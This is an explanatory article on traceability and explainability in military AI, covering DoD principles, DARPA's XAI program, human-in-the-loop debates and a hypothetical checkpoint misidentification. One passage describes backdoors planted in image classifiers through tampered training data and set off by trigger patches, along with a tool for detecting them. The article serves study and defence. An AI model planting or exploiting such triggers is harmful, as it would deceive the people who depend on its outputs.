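# Traceable military AI and the pressure for machine-speed decisions

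## What do "traceable", "explainable" and "machine speed" mean in military AI?

Traceable military AI is AI that an armed force can audit. The people responsible for it understand how its developers built it, can reconstruct what it did in use and can find out, at least some of the time, why it produced a particular result. The US Department of Defense lists traceability among its principles for AI. The department also wants to act faster than its opponents, in some cases at machine speed, which is too fast for a person to review each action before the system takes it. The two aims conflict when a person has to take time to understand a machine's output before acting on it.

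An operator might be watching video from a drone above a checkpoint when software containing a neural network draws a box around a pickup truck and labels it "hostile vehicle" with a score of 0.93. She has about fifteen seconds to accept or reject the target before the truck reaches the gate. The Forge, an Australian Defence publication, raises much the same problem: if nobody can explain why a model judged a vehicle hostile, should anyone act on that judgment, and who is responsible if it is wrong?

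*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an account of work at the Pentagon's research agency, lists a typical user's questions, which fit her case well. Why did the software choose this label and not "farm truck"? When does it succeed with vehicles like this one, and when does it fail? When should she trust it, and how does she correct an error? Somebody could have prepared most of the answers months earlier. For example, she could have learned in training how often the software mistook farm trucks for armed ones at dusk in tests. Only the first question, about this particular truck, can't be answered before the truck appears.

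### Why a trained neural network is opaque

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed function f: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values and the final outputs are scores for the possible labels. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights. It runs labelled pictures through the network, measures the error in the scores and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this until the scores match the labels well enough. The finished network may hold millions of weights, and usually no single one stands for "gun barrel" or "truck". The information it uses to recognise trucks is spread over many weights that also help to classify other objects.

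A system can be opaque in this sense even to an engineer with full access, who could print every weight and repeat the calculation for this truck exactly, yet still have no reason to give the operator. As *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) puts it, a system can be transparent without being interpretable. Early AI programs, by contrast, drew logical inferences and could print the steps, but Gunning and Aha note that those steps often failed to give users what they needed and that the programs broke down on real-world complexity. The score of 0.93 doesn't supply a reason either, because it comes out of the same arithmetic as the label. It also may not equal the chance that the truck is hostile.

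Scientific American describes an early attempt to explain a neural network's mistake. A researcher named Pomerleau taught a network to steer a Humvee, training it for a few minutes on each trip. It drove well until the Humvee came to a bridge and swerved, and he grabbed the wheel in time. Working out what had gone wrong inside the "black box" of the network became part of his thesis.

Military software often stacks several components, such as neural networks and rule-based programs. According to *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), users need to understand each layer and how the layers combine. This will probably get harder. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that because war always involves limited knowledge, militaries face enormous pressure to build systems that adapt to unfamiliar situations, and that these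 systems are likely to be more opaque.

### Build records, logs and explanations

People use the word "traceability" to mean several things. For software engineers it mainly means links between the parts of a project. An international standard quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) defines it as the degree to which relationships can be established between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) says it should also show how a system worked, how it was created and for what purpose, in a form that explains the system's behavior. The term therefore covers build records, operating logs and explanations of single outputs. These differences matter for any argument about speed because each of the three takes time at a different moment.

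Developers write build records before a system is used. The *AI Principles supporting document* from the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, recommends that developers hand over their design methods, design documents and data sources. One format it mentions is the datasheet, a form where a dataset's creators record their assumptions, the population and period they sampled, how they cleaned and labelled the data, and its intended uses. For the checkpoint, a datasheet might show that nearly all the training pictures of pickup trucks came from one desert country in summer. Writing these documents can delay deployment but doesn't shorten the operator's fifteen seconds.

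The paper *Human-controllable AI* (2025) calls for logging each decision as the system runs, along with its input data, the version of the algorithm and any human intervention, and treats these logs as central to accountability. The version matters because developers retrain networks, and a retrained network may label the same truck differently. The Defense Innovation Board would also log who used a system and for what purpose. Some networks keep learning from streaming data that nobody can trace in full, so the board suggests software that automatically feeds the system hypothetical cases at intervals and stores the answers as a history of its behavior. Logging mainly demands more hardware. On small systems at the front, where weight and power are tightly limited, the board sees a trade-off between data storage and commanders' after-action reviews.

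An explanation of a single output describes why the system produced it, such as why it gave a particular truck a particular label. For a neural network, this is usually a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the network has computed its result but possibly well before anyone fires. A common form is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the score. The operator may see the heat map at once, or an investigator may generate it the next day if the log includes the image and the version of the network. The explanation slows the decision only if the system must finish computing it, or a person must read it, before the action goes ahead.

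### Why armed forces want them

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, says AI should do what people expect of it "for intelligible reasons" (Holland Michel, 2020). It isn't obvious why users should care about a system's reasons if it reliably does what they expect.

Part of the answer is calibrated trust, meaning trust that rises and falls with how often the machine is right. Gunning and Aha describe intelligence analysts whose algorithms produce many false alarms, and even a system that looks accurate can mislead its users this way. Suppose the checkpoint software marks 95 percent of hostile vehicles and wrongly marks 5 percent of harmless ones. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is hostile, 10,000 vehicles yield 95 correct marks and 495 false ones, so about one mark in six is right. Where half the vehicles are hostile, 19 marks in 20 are right.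 An operator should not trust the software equally on both roads, and to judge how far to trust it, she needs test data and knowledge of the local traffic more than an explanation of each mark.

Wood goes further and argues that trust does not require transparency. If testers try an opaque system under a great many conditions and it always works as intended, its users have grounds to think it capable and reliable. Soldiers already trust each other, and handlers trust military dogs, without being able to observe how the other thinks.

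This argument is good, but it depends heavily on the tests resembling the war. William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in the Royal Air Force, warns in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that a system may have reached right answers for wrong reasons, and that the same logic may later produce disastrously wrong ones. AIhub's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* (2022) describes a civilian example in which the computer scientist Fuxin Li applied an explanation algorithm to a network that identified COVID-19 in chest X-rays. He found that the network relied partly on a large letter "R", which marks the right side of the image. Tests on X-rays with the same markings could easily have missed the fault. Engineers can look for such faults without time pressure before a system goes into service.

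An enemy may also create the fault on purpose. Decoys, false signals and patterns designed to confuse a classifier exploit the features the network depends on, and an opponent has good reason to keep searching for these features after testing ends. In such cases, an explanation during the engagement could justify the delay. If the heat map highlights a painted panel on the roof and ignores the rest of the truck, the operator has a reason to hesitate that the score alone would not give her. Whether people under pressure use such hints is an empirical question.

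States that follow the law of war review new weapons before using them, and these reviews depend on build records and tests. The first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits indiscriminate attacks. Boothby asks whether good test results can satisfy a reviewer when it is unknown how the system gets from input to output. He doesn't conclude that every unexplained system is unlawful. He expects states to require different levels of trustworthiness for different functions, with near-absolute confidence for a decision to use nuclear weapons.

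Finally, after harm occurs, somebody has to establish what happened and who is responsible. The Defense Innovation Board spreads responsibility across those who design, buy and test a system, the commanders and operators who use it in hostilities, and the institutions that deal with violations afterwards. Logs can show which of these people did what, but they may not show why the network classified the truck as hostile. Boothby thinks machines compare badly with people in this respect, because others can usually identify, understand and learn from human mistakes, whereas with AI this may not be possible in time, or at all.

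### Tempo, and where the person stands

Military writers usually explain the value of speed through the observe-orient-decide-act cycle, or OODA loop, which the US Air Force officer and strategist John Boyd developed from his study of air combat. A fighter observes the situation, orients himself by fitting what he sees into a picture of what is going on, decides and acts. His action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. Tempo is how fast a force completes these cycles relative to its opponent. The slower side keeps responding to a situation that no longer exists. But Boyd gave great weight to orientation, and if a force's picture of the situation is false, completing the cycle faster only leads it to make mistakes sooner.

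At the checkpoint, the software does the observing and much of the orienting, and the person decides. An explanation is part of orientation and takes time just before the decision. As other steps are automated, that time becomes a more noticeable share of the cycle. Suppose a full cycle once took ten minutes and the operator's check took thirty seconds, or 5 percent of it. If machines cut everything else to twenty seconds, the same check takes up 60 percent of the cycle, and anyone who wants a higher tempo will try to shorten it next. The end point is machine speed, which a force can reach because a single threat leaves too little time for a human response, or because so many targets appear at once that no person can consider each of them.

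Tempo is easy to confuse with the speed at which a military adopts new technology. When Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, wrote in a January 2026 memo that "speed wins", he meant adoption. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his view that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment". An official report, Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, says he counts test-and-evaluation barriers among the "operational risks". Build records and reviews do slow adoption. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that adoption rates have displaced reliability as the measure of success. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads two U.S. directives of June 2026 as a shift to a more cautious stance, although faster adoption is still a stated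 aim of both.

How much a demand for explanation affects the speed of decisions depends on the person's role. A decision-support system proposes, ranks or describes targets and leaves the action to a human. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator. Some of these weapons are operator-supervised, meaning a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. Others act without such supervision.

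Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, match these arrangements to three familiar phrases. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function, then stops and waits for input. With a human "on the loop", it continues by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With the human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. The operator at the checkpoint is in the loop. Change one setting, so that the system fires unless she objects, and she is on the loop, with the same network, the same screen and the same fifteen seconds. What differs is the result if she does nothing. (US policy, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out, contains no general requirement for a human in the loop.)

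These phrases don't describe how well anyone understands the machine. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity and its relationship to a human controller as independent. A land mine, for example, has a very simple switch, but once armed it can detonate without anyone's approval, while an opaque network may only provide advice. The phrases also reveal little about how much the person contributes. An operator who approves every mark because she has no time to check is formally in the loop but adds almost nothing. Accepting a machine's output without adequate checking is a common tendency known as automation bias. DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the loop concept helped with simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful now that systems have grown more complex.

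The dispute is about whether militaries can keep requiring AI to be explainable while they compete on speed. One view is that rivals with faster, opaque systems will force them to drop the requirement. Boothby expects a state whose survival is at stake to vigorously pursue any technology that seems to offer a significant battlefield advantage. The opposing view is that most of what traceability requires adds no time to the engagement itself, and that a force that cannot find out why its systems fail will lose more from their errors than it gains from their speed.

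## What did DARPA's Explainable AI program build, and what did it find?

DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program tried to build systems that could explain their outputs to the people who use them. The agency conceived it in 2015, spent a year surveying researchers, asked for proposals in August 2016 and funded the research from May 2017 to 2021. The research teams tested their explanations on about 12,700 people. Explanations helped users in some tasks and hindered them in others, and the program ended without a method that suits every user.

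*Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA's page on the program, lists two goals. The first was to make models more explainable while keeping their predictions accurate, and the second was to enable users to understand, "appropriately trust" and manage the systems they work with. Trust is appropriate when it matches the system's reliability, so an explanation that leads a user to reject a wrong answer counts as a success.

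David Gunning, the program's first manager, told prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016) to expect eight to twelve development teams, each with roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year. DARPA chose eleven teams to build explainable systems and a twelfth to study the psychology of explanation. At those rates, the eleven would have cost about $9 million to $22 million a year, which is small for a Pentagon technology program.

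### An analyst and a drone operator

DARPA set the teams two kinds of problem. In the first, an intelligence analyst searches a huge store of video, images and text. Software picks out events that may interest her, such as two trucks being loaded, and explains each recommendation. She then decides which ones to report or pursue.

The other problem concerned autonomous systems, with a simulated drone as the standard example. The drone's software learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions in a simulator and adjusting itself to get more of a numerical reward. It then flies a mission and explains its behavior in an after-action review, and the operator decides which tasks to give it in future. Gunning wanted explanations only of high-level decisions and told bidders to leave out low-level motor control.

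As Gunning described them, neither problem requires the user to respond within seconds. The analyst works through a queue, and the drone operator reads the explanation after the flight, whereas the woman at the checkpoint has fifteen seconds to decide. So the program's results are better evidence on whether explanations work at all than on whether they work when users must decide quickly.

The teams' early test problems also did not closely resemble war. Gunning and Aha list the strategy game StarCraft II, Atari games, driving simulators, videos of people cooking and questions about everyday photographs. Three teams worked on both autonomy and data analysis, three on autonomy alone and five on data analysis alone.

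### The assumed trade-off and three ways around it

DARPA assumed at the start that the most accurate methods are the least explainable. Gunning drew this as a graph of accuracy against explainability. Deep neural networks were at the accurate, opaque end. Decision trees, which sort a case by a series of simple questions (does the vehicle have six wheels? is it carrying a load?) that anyone can follow, were at the other. The graph was "notional", meaning it wasn't based on measurements, although the program's managers later wrote that it agreed with the research of the time. They hoped to shift the whole curve outward, so that designers could get more explainability at any given level of accuracy.

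The program took three approaches to this. One, deep explanation, changes a neural network, or the way engineers train it, so that it learns features people can name. A team led by Raytheon BBN, for example, matched individual units inside a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. The team's software could then report that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars.

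A second group worked on interpretable models, which are built with a structure that a person can follow, such as a list of rules or a diagram of causes. The University of Texas at Dallas built on a family of models that combine logic with probability and include decision trees as a simple case. Users could inspect the models, correct them and add background knowledge.

Model induction is a way to explain an opaque system without changing it or looking inside it. Researchers feed the system many inputs, record the outputs and infer a simpler model of how it gets from one to the other. This is attractive to an armed force that buys software from a company unwilling to reveal how it works. But the simpler model may match the system's behavior on the inputs tested and fail on others.

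### RISE: explaining a picture by hiding parts of it

RISE, short for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, is an example of a method that works from outside a classifier, without access to its weights. It came from Boston University, which belonged to the team led by the University of California, Berkeley. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) describes how to find which parts of an image matter to the classifier by repeatedly hiding random parts and seeing how the score changes.

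The software starts with a grid much coarser than the image and randomly sets each cell to 1, meaning visible, with probability p, and otherwise to 0. It smoothly enlarges the grid to slightly more than the size of the image, then crops it at a random offset so that the cell edges fall in different places each time. Multiplying the image by the resulting mask blacks out some areas, dims others and leaves the rest unchanged. The software runs the classifier on the masked image, records the score for the label in question, and repeats the process with a new mask.

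After N masks, the importance of a pixel λ is approximately

S(λ) ≈ [f(I⊙M₁)·M₁(λ) + … + f(I⊙Mₙ)·Mₙ(λ)] / (N·E[M]), with n = N.

Here I is the image, Mᵢ is a mask, f(I⊙Mᵢ) is the classifier's score for the masked image, and E[M] is the average visibility of a pixel across the masks. S(λ) is the average score when pixel λ was visible. Colouring each pixel by this number gives the heat map.

For example, suppose a photo of a truck has only three parts: a long tube on the truck's bed, the cab and the road. The classifier's score for "hostile vehicle" is 0.9 when the tube and the cab are both visible, 0.6 when the tube is visible without the cab, and 0.1 whenever the tube is hidden. Three parts allow eight masks, and each is equally likely if p is one half. The average score is 0.75 over the four masks that show the tube, 0.5 over those that show the cab and 0.425 over those that show the road.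 The road has no effect on the score, yet its value on the map is 0.425, the average over all eight masks. A value therefore means little by itself, and the user has to compare it with the values elsewhere in the same image.

Petsiuk and colleagues built their masks from coarse grids because hiding each pixel independently allows an enormous number of possible masks, and because tiny, scattered changes can swing a network's score for no sensible reason.

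In their opening example, a widely used network called ResNet50 detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The heat map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suspect that the training pictures contained too few black sheep. In another photo, of two birds, the network gave "person" a score of 39 percent, and the heat map showed that most of the evidence for that label came from the bird on the left.

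They also proposed two tests of whether a heat map is right about the network. The deletion test removes pixels in order of their supposed importance, and the network's score should fall quickly if the map is accurate. The insertion test adds the pixels back to a blurred image, and the score should rise quickly. The usual alternative was to check whether the map highlighted the same object that a person would. But a network may recognise a cow by the grass around it, and a map that highlights the grass would then be correct even though it looks wrong to a person.

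RISE's design limits it in three ways. The map shows where the evidence is in an image, but not whether colour, shape or texture made the difference. A half-hidden photograph is unlike any image in the network's training data, and Petsiuk and colleagues warn that the classifier may label an oval patch of visible pixels on a plain background as a balloon. Every mask requires another run of the network, so a more reliable map takes more computing.

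### Explaining what a learning agent did

A drone or a game-playing agent makes thousands of decisions, and each one changes the situation for the next, whereas an image classifier produces one output per picture. Oregon State University's team tried to make this kind of agent explainable by combining ordinary programming with neural networks.

A programmer writes the agent as a normal program but leaves some decisions open, such as which enemy unit to attack. Gunning and Aha call these choice points. The agent then runs in a simulator many times, and reinforcement learning trains a separate neural network for each choice point. Anyone who knows the programming language can read the rest of the program, but these networks are opaque.

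Next, the team's software trains an explanation network for each decision network. The explanation network reduces the decision's logic to a few features. These features are also neural network outputs, so they have no names, and people who know the game write descriptions of them. When a user asks about a decision, the system shows the descriptions of the features that mattered, along with a heat map.

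The explanations seem most likely to go wrong when people attach descriptions to features. If an expert labels a feature "enemy is weak on the left" when it tracks something else, the explanation will read well but mislead its users. Oregon State intended its interface for test pilots who examine an agent before accepting it, so they at least have time to notice such a mistake.

In its own user research, the team compared several combinations of explanations and found that some had real strengths but none was clearly best. The researchers began to suspect that users struggled to form a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent model of the game. They built a new agent that planned with an explicit model, and the results were encouraging. They then realised that participants were exhausting themselves trying to work out how to assess the agent, so they gave them a fixed procedure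 called After-Action Review for AI.

The Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) came closer to a military setting. Its team, which included the Army Cyber Institute, worked on an agent that flew a simulated drone. PARC added a layer between the neural networks and the user to translate the networks' patterns into terms people use. One display traced the flight on a map and divided it into segments that the user could ask about individually. Another let the user examine the drone's strengths and predict how it would perform on a mission. Carnegie Mellon University developed methods that use system logs to identify which parts of the training data most influenced an agent's behavior, information an investigator would want after an accident.

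### How the program judged an explanation

DARPA assigned a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition to study the psychology of explanation. According to the team's model, a good explanation improves the user's mental model of the system, meaning her idea of how it works and what it will do. A better mental model should help her perform the task and know when to rely on the system.

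The agency had wanted a computer model of this process that could predict how good an explanation would be. The program's managers and its lead evaluator conceded in a 2021 retrospective that this "proved to be a bridge too far". The team instead delivered a descriptive model and a set of measures, so developers still had to test each explanation on people to learn whether it was useful. The deletion test for RISE can't replace testing on people, because a heat map can be perfectly accurate about the network without helping the person looking at it.

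The program measured whether users were satisfied with an explanation, could predict the system's behavior in new situations, did the task better, and relied on the system at the right times. Helping users correct the system's errors counted as "extra credit". Under the experimental plan, people would use the explainable system with full, partial, or no explanations, while a control group would use a standard system that could not explain itself. Turning the explanations off isolates their effect on the user. The control group is also necessary because making a system explainable may change its accuracy, and a commander would want to know whether the explainable system, with its explanations, works better than the one she already has.

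The US Naval Research Laboratory, the program's independent evaluator, was supposed to set common problems for the teams to compete on in the second phase. The program dropped this plan and let the teams explore a wider range of tasks, so it never directly ranked their methods. The laboratory instead developed a system for scoring the design of each user study, including its participants, hypotheses and analysis.

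About 10,800 of the 12,700 participants, or 85 percent, took part without supervision on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. A researcher guided the remaining 1,900 or so. Numbers this large help researchers detect modest effects, but online workers are a poor substitute for trained soldiers or analysts.

### When explanations helped, and when they didn't

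Matt Turek, who took over the program in 2019, summarised its user studies in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a briefing from the program's final year. People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. But liking an explanation is weak evidence that it helps, and the effects on performance depended on the circumstances.

Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for users to need them. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, and they were particularly valuable in unusual situations for which the system had little preparation. But the mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make users perform worse.

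These findings are in tension because users don't know in advance which outputs are wrong. Suppose a classifier errs in 5 cases out of 100 and each explanation takes ten seconds to read. A user who reads them all spends 1,000 seconds to catch at most five errors, or at least 200 seconds per error. An analyst may find that worthwhile, but the operator at the checkpoint doesn't have the time. The system could show explanations only when its confidence is low, but then someone has to trust its confidence estimates.

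Some of the individual studies show what an explanation can do when the user has time. Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on chest images that might show a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, a common battlefield injury. Their software explained a classification by showing earlier images, some with the condition and some without, chosen to best teach a viewer what the algorithm would decide. Turek reports that radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict the condition itself. This is strong evidence that they had formed a good mental model of the algorithm, but it isn't yet evidence of better diagnosis, because they would also need to know when the algorithm was wrong.

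A Carnegie Mellon tool helped people find backdoors in image classifiers. An attacker who can tamper with training data may plant a backdoor, which leaves the classifier working normally until a trigger, such as a coloured patch, appears in the image. The tool altered images to reveal possible triggers. A person could then crop a suspicious patch, paste it onto other pictures and see whether the label changed. As of September 2020, a person using the tool detected backdoors better than automated detectors did alone. The team also found that an approximate copy of the trigger could activate the backdoor, so people other than the original attacker could exploit it.

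In Berkeley's self-driving studies, users gave the car advice as written rules, and the car changed its behavior. Turek says this improved safety and raised users' trust significantly more than explanations alone did. It makes sense that people would value being able to correct a system more than just hearing its reasons. But the program's goal was for users' trust to be deserved in each situation, and an increase in trust doesn't show that it was.

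### Did explanation cost accuracy?

The retrospective reports that the tradeoff between accuracy and explainability was weaker than DARPA had expected, and that explainability sometimes improved performance. The proposed reason is that training a system to explain itself provides extra information about the world, which may help it learn better features than it would from the labels alone.

The clearest numbers come from a method called Guided Zoom. It finds the evidence in an image that supported a network's initial prediction and compares it with the evidence the network relied on in training. If the two don't match, the method can change the prediction. On a set of aircraft images, accuracy rose from 87.5 percent for a conventional network to 88.9 percent, which removes about one error in nine. Accuracy rose from 82.3 to 85.0 percent on birds and from 86.9 to 88.3 percent on dogs.

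These results refute the claim that explanation always reduces accuracy, but they support little beyond that. The gains are small and come from benchmark pictures, and in Guided Zoom the software uses an explanation algorithm to check its own work, so no person has to read an explanation. The retrospective cautions that the benefit may not hold in all cases and that significant work remains to find out when it does. Later research has examined the loss of accuracy more closely.

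### What came out of it, and what DARPA is doing now

DARPA's main deliverable was a public toolkit of the program's code, papers and lessons. The agency had planned for others to refine such tools and move them into defense or commercial use, and the retrospective recommends the toolkit to anyone who deploys AI in operational settings. The plan and the recommendation reflect a hope that the tools will reach military users, but they are not evidence that soldiers came to rely on them.

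The retrospective concludes that there is no universal solution to explainable AI. A doctor explains a diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a review board, and an AI system would likewise have to adjust its explanations for an engineer, a commander and a lawyer. Software that could do this was still well beyond the state of the art in 2021. The retrospective also found that the best teams combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction, and that researchers often needed prompting to work across disciplines.

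Turek next turned to decisions that have no right answer, such as a choice between two harmful courses of action. Because an evaluator can't score a machine's accuracy on these decisions, he proposed giving the same scenarios to the machine and to a group of trusted human decision-makers, then measuring how closely its pattern of choices resembled theirs. In related work, the defense contractor CoVar (2026) announced a DARPA contract in April to model the attributes of individual decision-makers and align AI with them, with the stated aim of making people more willing to delegate. This approach addresses trust but doesn't necessarily explain the AI's decisions.

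Another program, CLARA, returns to the idea of designing systems to be understandable from the start. Daigle (2026), in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*, reports that it will tightly combine machine learning with automated reasoning, which derives conclusions from explicit rules and can prove that they follow. DARPA wants to combine the speed and flexibility of machine learning with the verifiability of automated reasoning. Proposals were due in April 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*, and the suggested uses include planning courses of action, medical decisions and supply chains.

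The most direct successor to XAI is AI Forge, which DARPA developed with the US National Science Foundation in response to a request in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. The plan describes much the same problem as Gunning's 2016 briefing. In a passage that Breaking Defense quotes, it says that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". The models are now large language models, which are far bigger than the image classifiers that most XAI teams studied.

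DARPA's *AI Forge* (June 2026), a guide for university researchers, sets the goal of "operational interpretability", meaning explanations that remain reliable outside routine settings. According to the guide, many existing methods show that a feature mattered but not which mechanism inside the model caused the decision. It also warns that explanations that require an expert can't keep up with the number of systems in use, and that automating them risks "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a system too much. The guide calls for ways to explain agents that plan, use tools and fail only after a long series of steps, and for verifiable records that let investigators find the cause of a failure afterwards.

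DARPA emphasizes speed much more here than it did in 2016. It says national security systems must be able to act faster than traditional human oversight allows. It acknowledges that checking every action beforehand can cause prohibitive delays, and suggests requiring advance approval only when the stakes are high. Automatic monitors would thus do much of the checking that XAI left to a person reading an explanation, and people would examine the record later.

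AI Forge is still at an early stage. The program drew nearly 130 responses to its request for information, according to DARPA's *AI Forge* web page. The website of its research forum, run through GovSignals, already lists a second round of challenges, with the next schedule due on 23 October. The new question for interpretability is whether anyone can detect an emerging failure early enough to act on it.

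## What does the Pentagon's traceability principle require, and is it followed?

The Pentagon's traceability principle requires that the people responsible for an AI system understand it well enough to do their jobs, and that auditors can check how developers built it. It does not require the system to explain each output. It is less clear whether projects follow the principle. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials about ten military AI projects in 2025. Most projects had taken some steps toward the department's guidelines, but officials from four reported a gap in their formal requirements, and officials from three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs once it was in use.

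### The wording of "traceable"

In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Its supporting document recommended datasheets and logs. Mark Esper, then secretary of defense, adopted all five principles in a February 2020 memorandum, but he changed some of the wording in ways that affect who has to understand a system.

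Under the Board's draft on traceability, the department's "AI engineering discipline" should be advanced enough for technical experts to understand its systems. Because this standard applied to the discipline as a whole, the department could meet it even if one hurried project kept no records. The 2020 text closes this gap by covering the AI capabilities themselves, which the department "will" develop and deploy so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of them.

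The adopted principle replaced the Board's "technical experts" with "relevant personnel". Under the draft, it would have been enough for the engineers to understand the checkpoint software's classifier. The adopted wording can also cover the operator, her commander and the lawyer who reviews the weapon, but it doesn't list them, so someone on each project has to decide who counts as relevant.

The word "appropriate" lets the required level of understanding vary with the job. An operator needs to know that the software makes more mistakes at dusk, but not how training adjusted its weights. This is sensible, since nobody could do the operator's job if they also had to learn an engineer's. But it also makes it easy for a program manager under pressure to decide that very little understanding is enough.

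People must understand "the technology, development processes, and operational methods", which means knowing what kind of system they have, how its developers made it, and how a unit is supposed to use it. The principle also calls for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A method is auditable if someone other than the developer can check it. For instance, if a company claims that its classifier finds 95 percent of hostile vehicles, a government tester should be able to obtain the test images, repeat the test and get the same figure.

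None of these phrases refers to individual outputs, so a project could satisfy the principle with a neural network that nobody can interpret, if it documented the data, design and tests and taught the right people what the system can and can't do. The principle is most naturally read as letting commanders demand explanations where a job needs them, but not requiring them to. On a stricter reading, "operational methods" might include how the system arrives at its results in use, and an "appropriate" understanding for a person who approves strikes might include the reason for each recommendation. But a requirement that burdensome would normally be stated explicitly.

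An armed force can replace an explainable classifier with a faster, opaque one without breaching the principle, but it must be able to inspect the new classifier's training data and tests.

### What "governable" adds

The governability principle requires engineers to design AI that fulfils its intended functions and has "the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences". The department must also be able "to disengage or deactivate" a deployed system that shows unintended behavior. Disengaging a system means taking it out of the task, perhaps by handing control back to a person, and deactivating it means switching it off.

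Governability depends on traceability, although the two are listed under separate headings. People can identify unintended behavior only if they have a record of what the designers intended and can monitor what the system does. Suppose the checkpoint software starts to mark ambulances as hostile. An officer with a written statement of the system's purpose and a running count of its marks can see that something is wrong and withdraw the software. Without them, she may have only a vague impression that it is marking vehicles as hostile too readily.

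The wording here also changed between the draft and the memorandum. The Board had called for "human or automated disengagement" and for a way to stop systems that show "unintended escalatory or other behavior". Esper's text omits both phrases, so it doesn't specify whether a person or another machine does the stopping. It also no longer mentions escalation, the danger that opposing systems will react to each other faster than people can intervene. "Unintended behavior" is broad enough to cover escalation, so the omission mainly changes the emphasis.

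The principle also sets no limit on how long a switch can take to work. A ten-second delay would be fine for software that plans supply deliveries, but a switch that slow would do little to stop a weapon that fires one second after it detects a target. The principle does not require a person to approve the use of force, a subject the department covers in Directive 3000.09.

### From five principles to 64 tasks

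In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a memorandum that turned the principles into a program called Responsible AI. Its six tenets cover governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, cooperation with outside partners, and the AI workforce.

The tenets on warfighter trust and requirements validation are the most relevant to traceability. Warfighter trust covers training and a testing framework with real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence, and user feedback. Requirements validation means including Responsible AI in a project's requirements, the formal statement of what a system has to do. Contractors build to those requirements, so a duty to supply training records is much easier to enforce if it is written into them.

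Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, says in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets aren't rules. She explains that they come from a memo, not a "department instruction", though the department has signalled that its staff should implement them.

A year later the department published its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which divides the work into 64 lines of effort. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the report of the October 2026 review, these were meant to produce the tools, processes and resources for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office writes the guidance. The components (the armed services and defense agencies) carry it out and find the staff and money themselves. This lets the Navy and an intelligence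 agency adapt the guidance to very different systems, but it also means each component weighs traceability against everything else in its budget.

The Pathway presents responsibility as a way to adopt AI faster. By GAO's account, the reasoning is that Responsible AI builds trust and accuracy, and trust overcomes hesitation. This is plausible, because commanders may not use a system they distrust, but it has no direct bearing on how fast decisions are made.

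### The records behind one wrong mark

Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project since 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. In the example below, a much smaller project supplies the checkpoint's classifier. The details are invented, but each record corresponds to a phrase in the 2020 principles.

| Record | What it holds for the checkpoint classifier | Phrase it serves |
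|---|---|---|
| Statement of use | Marks armed pickup trucks on video from one type of drone, in daylight, for an operator who decides | "Intended functions" |
| Datasheet | 40,000 labelled pictures, with the place, the season and the people who labelled them | "Data sources" |
| Training record | The network's design, the training settings and a stored copy of version 4 | "Design procedure and documentation" |
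| Test report | Error rates by distance and vehicle type, with the test images | "Auditable methodologies" |
| Operator's guide and training roll | Known weaknesses, and the names of those who have learned them | "Appropriate understanding" |
| Operating log | Each image, score, software version and operator's response, with the time | "Operational methods" |
| Monitoring plan | Who checks the error rate, and at what level they withdraw the system | "Disengage or deactivate" |

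One February evening, version 4 gives a farm truck loaded with irrigation pipes a score of 0.93 for "hostile vehicle". The operator accepts the mark after nine seconds, and the guards fire on the truck.

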